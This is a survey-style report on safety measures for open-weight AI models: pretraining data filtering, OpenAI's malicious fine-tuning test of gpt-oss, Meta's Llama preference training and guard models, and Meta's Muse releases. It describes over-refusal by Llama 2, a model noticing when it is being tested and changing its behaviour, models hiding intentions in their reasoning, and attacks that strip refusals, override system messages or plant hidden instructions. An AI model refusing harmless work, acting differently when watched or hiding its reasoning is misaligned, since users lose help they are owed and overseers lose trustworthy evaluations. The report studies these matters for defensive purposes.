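Casper and colleagues collect evidence that filtering has produced durable results when developers removed text about a whole field of science or engineering. Results have been worse for narrow scientific topics and for behavioural traits, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers also found that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers seldom publish.

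*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for why filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. Detailed scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of those documents. A model can learn rudeness or willingness to help from almost any text, and it needs no specialist facts to show either. Two earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien's team tested models from one of those studies and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

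This explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, filtering cannot replace refusal or preference training, because faults such as flattery don't come from a set of facts that a developer could remove from the training data.

Narrow topics are harder for a different reason. A model trained on the surrounding field may infer the missing part or learn it quickly. Removing the surrounding field too would strengthen the safeguard, but it would also remove more useful knowledge.

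This trade-off is especially difficult in cybersecurity. The same understanding of software helps people both attack and defend systems, and programming is one of the main reasons people buy access to language models. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an open problem, but Moonshot has since removed cyber data from the training of a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Filtering studies from 2026

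Newer research has tried to remove less of the useful text and make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could hide one paragraph about a disease from the model and keep the rest of the news article. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

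This token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while preserving more biology ability. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent reduction in computing power was about 30 times.

Token filtering also worked better with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The models trained with token filtering declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that combines filtering with refusal training would need to check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

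The same study found a smaller benefit from document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, than that paper did. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, compared with 13 times for the best form of token filtering. The choice of test may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Rathi and Radford counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, and it might reach that point before it could answer expert questions.

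Filtering can also be combined with training that suppresses what the model knows about the filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents containing 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore its ability to predict such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Performance on general text barely changed.

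The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. Suppression slowed retraining in these experiments, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. On medical exam questions, suppression's lead over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the attack.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

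The researchers had taken those sequences from an established protein database, so they easily found the missing data. The protection from filtering is likely to last longer when the missing material is scarce or takes expertise to assemble. Filtering therefore works better for unpublished laboratory know-how than for facts in public databases, though unpublished know-how is also less likely to be in the training data.

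### What a developer would need to copy it

Computing power is the smallest obstacle to filtering. Filtering used between 0.61% and 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model, depending on how much text went to the classifier. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 processors. The share could be lower for a larger model, because the computing needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it.

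A good definition of the hazard is harder to obtain. O'Brien's team built its keyword list from papers that biosecurity researchers had already labelled. The same collection supplied the attack data and was closely tied to the test questions, so the filter matched the test unusually well. A developer concerned about chemistry or cyberattacks would need its own examples and experts to check them. It would also need filters that work in every language in its data, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models learned from mainly English text. Any scientific text the developer adds in later training needs the same checks.

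The developer also has to decide on filtering early, because the filter must be in place before pretraining, the most expensive part of development. Refusal training can wait until a model is nearly ready for release. If the filter misses something, the developer may find out only after the training run, and fixing the mistake could mean starting again. O'Brien's team trained its whole set of models under a computing contract worth $476,000, which allowed it to compare several filters, but a company training one very large model may have only one attempt. A company that builds on somebody else's pretrained model cannot filter the original data.

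Filtering also removes some harmless knowledge. Customers in medicine or biology may notice gaps that don't show up in general tests, and they can choose a competitor's unfiltered model. The developer bears this disadvantage in every copy of the model, while much of the safety benefit goes to people who never use it.

Developers and governments can also use filtering to hide information for other reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censorship, warns that keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and that more advanced classifiers can remove viewpoints. A developer could reduce this concern by publishing its filtering rules, but a detailed list of hazardous terms might also help an attacker find the missing material.

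### What the team released, and who has used it

The team published 18 models, including unfiltered, filtered and circuit-breaking versions, along with the training data and the code for filtering and testing. It withheld the documents that the filters removed. Developers can therefore inspect the method and rerun much of it without receiving a ready-made collection of hazardous text.

Researchers have reused the models, as Rosati and colleagues did for their attacks, and Rathi and Radford built on the idea of filtering with a classifier. The study's influence on commercial releases is harder to trace. Google, OpenAI and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful material by the time *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so their use of filtering is not evidence that they adopted it from this paper. *Deep Ignorance* states that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details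 of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both are documented cases of hazard filtering, but they too apply the general idea rather than O'Brien's method.

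"Filtering" in a model's documents can also refer to steps much less relevant to biological weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from pretraining data. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

Support for filtering is now stronger than the evidence that developers use it. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped produce the main evidence for the method, considers data curation and audits with full model access the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also recommends data curation before development begins. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, but the recommendation does not show that Z.ai has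 filtered its own models' data this way.

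## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could obtain

OpenAI was the only developer in Casper and colleagues' survey that reported testing an open-weight model after deliberately modifying it for harm. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 with a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models and had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The release shows how a company with its own safety research applies it to a model it will no longer control.

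According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced plans to release open models in March 2025, and the company postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-centre processor. The smaller one can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Protections inside and outside the weights

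OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes protections at several stages of training. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets.

To train gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the company's written safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. On a set of conversations designed to be difficult, gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, in 10 of 11 categories of forbidden content. It did worst on requests for non-violent illicit advice, where about 31% of its answers were unsafe.

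OpenAI also trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model should give priority to rules that the company running it writes in a "system message", then to the app developer's instructions, then to the user's. The models did this less reliably than o4-mini. The larger model kept its system message secret in 83% of tests, compared with 99% for o4-mini, and resisted attempts to override it in 78%, compared with 92%. This matters because a company running its own copy has none of OpenAI's other controls and may rely on the system message to prevent misuse.

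Both models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI chose not to penalise undesirable content in that reasoning during training. Its earlier research had found that such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Deployers can therefore monitor the reasoning for warning signs, but OpenAI tells them to filter it before showing it to users.

OpenAI left the rest of the protection to deployers, warning that some will need extra safeguards to match those in its own services. Ruiz and Patel likewise tell IBM's customers in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that the models come without content filters.

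OpenAI already had most of these methods. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes a training process similar to o4-mini's, so in-house research is the simplest explanation for the safety training in gpt-oss. Reusing that research probably took little extra work.

### Who the imagined attacker is

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the malicious fine-tuning test. The team set out to measure the most harm a capable attacker could cause with gpt-oss. Developers had usually estimated an open-weight model's risk by counting how often it refused unsafe requests.

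OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption depends more on limits to the attacker's expertise than on limits to the budget. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, and the attacker could afford that.

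Few people who upload abliterated models have anything like these resources, which makes the test demanding. If the hypothetical attacker achieves little, that is reassuring about most real attackers.

### What training the attacker gets

The team used reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and strengthens those that earn a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, so the model's refusal training would do little to stop an attacker who could do the same. The model also kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

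They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and private biology datasets. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, another closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into real procedures for gpt-oss to find.

The team trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a browser and a command line with standard hacking tools, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

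For comparison, they tested three open-weight models on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how an open model performed with web access. The closed model was a version of o3 trained not to refuse. On cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary version of o3, which rarely refused those tasks.

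### The biology and cyber results

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required protections. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level.

The team ran four biology tests of its own. The expert scores below are percentages, but OpenAI did not calculate them all the same way.

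| Test | Task | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20 | Above the experts, about level with the three open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that normally require experience or contacts in the field | 80 | No higher than the experts, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54 | Below the experts, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
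| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in procedures that are not available online | 36.4 | Below the experts, ahead of the three open models |

Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, however, o3 also ranks first on tacit knowledge. The results may differ because the card covers the final model, while the paper covers a slightly earlier version.

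SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Cyber training helped much less. The altered model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI put it 3 points below o3's. Without help, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks. The two documents disagree about whether any model succeeded with hints.

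Much of the biology gain had come from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the cyber tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker working on a live system would probably be detected.

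### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft and private details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. It added training data on faulty procedures and introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the model could not have seen online. It also updated a virology test, tried a stronger set-up for the cyber agent and reported refusals separately from other failures.

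OpenAI explains why it declined the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted every evaluation to let the model produce several attempts and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further gain.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model was dangerous, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap.
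- They wanted an estimate of how far an open model could help by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, which are mostly harmless stand-ins.

The third reply is weak. Attackers would ask openly harmful questions, and an unrestricted open model is most useful for those because closed models are more likely to refuse them. OpenAI gives no reasons in the card for not acting on the eight less urgent recommendations it left unaddressed.

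### The added-risk argument

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because at least one existing model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. Both findings supported the decision to release.

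The second finding concerns added risk. Withholding a new model protects people very little if criminals can already download one that is nearly as useful to them. OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to reduce harm after publishing the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because fine-tuning those models too would have made gpt-oss stand out less.

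But the baseline can rise quickly. Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2 while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio to include them in its analysis, which compared gpt-oss with a weaker DeepSeek model. OpenAI then ran its own comparison and found the two new models competitive with its altered version of gpt-oss. These releases had reduced the added risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although it could still help an attacker as much as before.

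Suppose developers agree to release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model on a test of hazardous biology. After ten releases, the best score could be 30 points higher, even if every developer followed the rule. Developers who test least could also set the baseline for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues say that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of small advances could reach dangerous levels.

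The High threshold provides that absolute limit, so it is the stronger part of OpenAI's case. But the altered model was not far below the threshold. It performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

The result also depends on the attack methods of 2025. The gpt-oss weights will stay the same while attackers gain better tools, better data and cheaper computing. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have produced a more dangerous model, including more varied training data, specialist hacking software and groups of agents that divide up the work. They also did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. An attacker could do any of these years after release, so a single test before release cannot set a permanent upper limit on how dangerous the model could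 become.

### Whether the data filtering worked

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing the biology data had made gpt-oss less capable in biology. They compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. If the reduction had worked, o4-mini should have done better on biology after the team removed the refusals from both models, but the two performed about equally.

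Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment mainly tested halving certain datasets, and a model trained on half the usual text about a subject may still learn it. The experiment also compared two different models, whereas *Deep Ignorance* trained matching models with and without filtering. The result is therefore weak evidence against removing nearly all of the hazardous text.

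Neither the reduced biology data nor the refusal training gave gpt-oss much protection against a skilled attacker. OpenAI's case for release depended on the model not being capable enough to cause severe harm. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability, and say that safe releases would then need new approaches, such as tamper-resistant training.

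No outside group appears to have repeated the full test on gpt-oss and published the results. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI kept the altered weights private and described the training only in outline, so outsiders would have to rebuild the attack at considerable expense.

### A guard model for deployers

Later in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that deployers can use to add some of the filtering that gpt-oss lacks. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. A deployer gives the model a written policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A school and a hospital could therefore use the same model with different policies.

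*PAM* (2025), a paper on training moderation filters, includes an outside test of the smaller version. That version's F1 scores on several safety benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 and averaged about 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses harmful content or flags harmless content. These scores suggest that the model is useful to a company that wants a filter, but not reliable on every kind of content.

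### No successor by late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss by November 2026. It still used gpt-oss-120b in its August 2026 speed tests of a new chip, reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

OpenAI also released the weights of Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data in text, in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* explains that the model labels existing text and does not write any, so testing whether it could teach someone to make a weapon would have little purpose. There is no sign that OpenAI has repeated the malicious fine-tuning test for a newer open-weight language model.

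OpenAI's closed models have advanced a long way since the original test. OpenAI first placed a model at the "Critical" cyber level, which is above High, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. If it now prepared a more capable open-weight model, o3 would no longer be a useful stand-in for the best closed systems. Today's open models are also much stronger than Kimi K2 was in 2025, so a new release could add little risk compared with them and still exceed the High threshold.

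## Meta: Llama's published safety recipe and the later Muse models

Meta's Llama models are the clearest case of published alignment research reaching open-weight models. Meta built Llama's safety training largely on other laboratories' work and then published a detailed account of it, whereas OpenAI applied its own methods to gpt-oss. In 2026 Meta moved to a new family, Muse, keeping the first models closed before it began releasing weights again in August.

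### Preference training before Llama

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind established the basic method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and trained the robot to earn high scores from it. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

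In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. Anthropic used it to make a model helpful and harmless, and published much of its comparison data.

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 without such training, then released Llama 2 in July with chat versions that had it. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that Meta trained its safety reward model partly on Anthropic's published harmlessness comparisons. This is unusually direct evidence of adoption, because Meta used another laboratory's data as well as its idea.

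### How Meta trained Llama 2

The safety training had four parts:

1. Annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. Meta moved on after a few thousand of these examples.
2. Annotators compared pairs of answers, more than a million in all. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict.
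3. Meta trained the chat model to earn high rewards. The safety score counted if annotators had marked the prompt as potentially unsafe, or if the answer scored below 0.15 for safety. Otherwise the helpfulness score counted.
4. Meta generated answers with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give similar answers without the instruction. It kept only the answers that the safety reward model preferred.

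Meta also had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to make the models misbehave. For the 7-billion-parameter model, prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test that model this way.

On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about minority groups, the largest model's share of toxic output fell from 24.6% before chat training to 0.01% after it. Its score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 50% to 64%. These results are for unmodified models from 2023. Meta had chosen to filter little toxic text out of the pretraining data, partly so that people could use Llama to detect hate speech. The improvement therefore came from later training.

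### Direct preference optimisation in Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta adopted a simpler form of preference training that does not train the chat model against a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), from Stanford, had introduced this method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO).

The older method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from a starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under this rule satisfies:

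$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is difficult to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

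$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer averages this loss over all the comparisons. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Meta used, and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The expression in brackets is then about 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. In safety training, the preferred answer might refuse to explain how to make a weapon, while the rejected one explains it.

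*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's July 2024 report, says that DPO needed less computing power than the older method for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta ran six rounds of supervised training and DPO, and added a term to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely, a known weakness of DPO. Only 14 months after the Stanford paper on DPO, Meta released a 405-billion-parameter open model trained with it.

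### Refusing too much

Llama 2 also became known for refusing harmless requests. Meta measured false refusals at about 0.05% on its ordinary helpfulness prompts, but the rate was much higher on prompts that merely sounded dangerous. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* from such prompts, including "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The largest Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of the test's safe prompts outright.

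A model that refuses everything would never violate a safety policy, so the Llama 3 report gives both how often a model violated Meta's policy and how often it wrongly refused. Meta trained the model on borderline prompts with helpful answers as well as on harmful prompts with refusals. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety data to reach the same level of safety. Meta's published account of this trade-off is useful to other developers.

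Meta also tested whether Llama 3 405B would help attackers. A cyber study with 62 volunteers found no significant advantage over using the internet without the model. In another study, pairs of people spent six hours planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks, and the model again gave no significant advantage. Meta did not report first retraining the model to make it harmful, a step OpenAI later took with gpt-oss.

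The refusals were trained into the released weights, but further training could remove them. Lermen and colleagues (2023) retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on one processor for less than $200, and its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two tests. Commercial incentives probably helped preference training spread, because the same training that taught Llama to refuse also made it a better assistant.

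### Llama Guard and the other released tools

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model for companies that wanted a filter around their models. Meta made it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 14,000 labelled examples. The deployer gives it a list of forbidden categories and a conversation. It labels the user's prompt or the model's answer "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text violates. The deployer can change the list without retraining the guard.

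Adding Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3 cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Checking only the model's answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%, so a deployer may reasonably prefer this lighter setting. Meta later released a fourth version that also handles images, and Alibaba's Qwen team has since released its own guard models. Meta's other tools include Prompt Guard, a small model that detects jailbreaks and hidden malicious instructions, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code.

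The evidence that these tools are available is stronger than the evidence that deployers use them. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to AI products, supports Llama Guard, and several hosting companies have offered Llama Guard, but neither fact shows how many products run it. Meta itself is one documented user of these tools. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reports that the company deploys LlamaFirewall, its open-source system for protecting AI agents, to detect malicious instructions in the agents' inputs and audit their reasoning.

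### Meta's framework and its 2026 revision

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and set out which dangerous capabilities would lead Meta to restrict a model. Meta sorted models by whether they could help cause specific catastrophes, such as an attack that compromises a well-protected company from end to end.

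In April 2026 Meta renamed the document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and changed its main rules.

| Risk level | What puts a model there since 2026 | Rule in 2025 | Rule since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
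| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute | Release | Deploy |

For high-risk models, the policy loosened much less than the new wording makes it seem. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could already release such a model once protections had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard, which should bring more models under the restrictions. The change at the critical level matters more, because stopping is no longer the default.

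The revision added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Meta also promised to publish a safety report for each new frontier model and named two executives who decide whether to release it.

Meta gives example thresholds for these decisions. A model stays at moderate cyber risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each challenge. Meta wants a model above moderate risk in biology to respond safely to at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons. The minimum drops to 40% under each of a set of typical attacks.

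Meta's rules are stricter for open weights. Meta commits to considering attackers who can retrain the model, and to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. This is close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test. Taken literally, Meta's rules should make a high-risk model very hard to release with open weights, because its protections would have to withstand retraining, and no published form of refusal training does so reliably.

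### Muse Spark, kept closed at first

Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 to power its Meta AI assistant, reached that level. Meta rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. A downloaded copy of the model would not include the detection systems or the monitoring.

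The deployed system gave safe responses to 98% of BioTIER prompts, but that figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how the weights alone would behave. Meta had also filtered the pretraining data, yet Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Meta's filtering left far more biology knowledge in place than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did in their much smaller models.

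Meta published unfavourable results too. Attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Meta's model, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

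Meta continued to publish assessments of closed versions, including the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, it again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards.

### Muse Glimmer, released with a shorter account

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta trained it partly on Muse Spark's outputs. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification.

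Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, describes supervised training on safety examples and reinforcement learning that rewards safe and helpful behaviour. Much of this training is for work as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software, and covers when to ask permission, how to resist malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document, and what personal information to share. In a test of hidden instructions, attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, both of similar size.

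| Subject | Llama 3 report, open weights | Muse Spark report, closed | Muse Glimmer card, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Violation rates | Rates on several tests, some for the whole service | No rate |
| False refusals | Reported | Reported on three tests | No rate |
| Chemistry and biology | Study with human participants | Tests of knowledge, laboratory skills and obstacles to an attack | Similar tests, with fewer details |
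| Cybersecurity | Tests and a study with volunteers | Tests of knowledge and practical attacks | Inferred from Muse Spark |
| Loss of control | Not a separate category | Tested | Inferred from Muse Spark |

Meta classed Glimmer as outside "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, so it did not have to meet the framework's requirements. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution. Glimmer scored below Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 on all six chemistry and biology benchmarks in the card, and Meta concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. OpenAI made the same kind of added-risk argument for gpt-oss, though the Glimmer card includes no malicious fine-tuning test.

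Inferring Glimmer's cyber rating from Muse Spark is reasonable on raw ability alone. But Meta had also counted Muse Spark's refusals and Meta's own monitoring for cyber misuse in that model's favour. People who run Glimmer themselves can remove its refusals, and Meta doesn't monitor their use.

Meta advises deployers to put additional guardrails around Glimmer, much as it did for Llama, but the release files it lists do not include a guard model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rated Glimmer more open than Llama 4 Maverick, partly because Meta disclosed more about its methods. The Llama 3 report remains much more useful, however, to a developer who wants to copy Meta's safety training.

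### The larger Muse Spark becomes downloadable

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public.

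Meta also states that the model met the release thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new name suggests that Meta has revised, or at least renamed, the framework again since April. Meta did not explain in the announcement how a successor to a model with high chemical and biological risk had qualified for open release. The additional training may have made the model refuse more often, but refusals alone would not be enough to qualify it under the April rules, which also cover attackers who retrain the model.

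Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta cannot recall the weights once they are released, so publishing the report after the release limits what outside reviewers can achieve.

Retraining a model this large takes far more hardware than retraining Glimmer, but Meta has made the software side easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in TorchTitan, a free training library. Businesses need such tools to adapt the model, but attackers can use them too.

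### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

In July 2025, before Muse existed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta might need to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks from superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Muse Spark's high-risk rating later gave Meta a specific reason to keep that model's weights private.

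Meta also had commercial reasons. It had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired expensive researchers. *Life After Llama* (2026) interprets the closed release as an attempt to improve Meta's own products and compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 six months later, so safety alone is less likely to explain the original closure, unless the additional training greatly reduced the risk.

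Competition is also the most visible reason for the return to open weights. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) places the August release amid growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's goal of making American open models the best in the world. Zuckerberg also makes a safety argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objects to concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions. That argument supports wide access, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is safe to publish.

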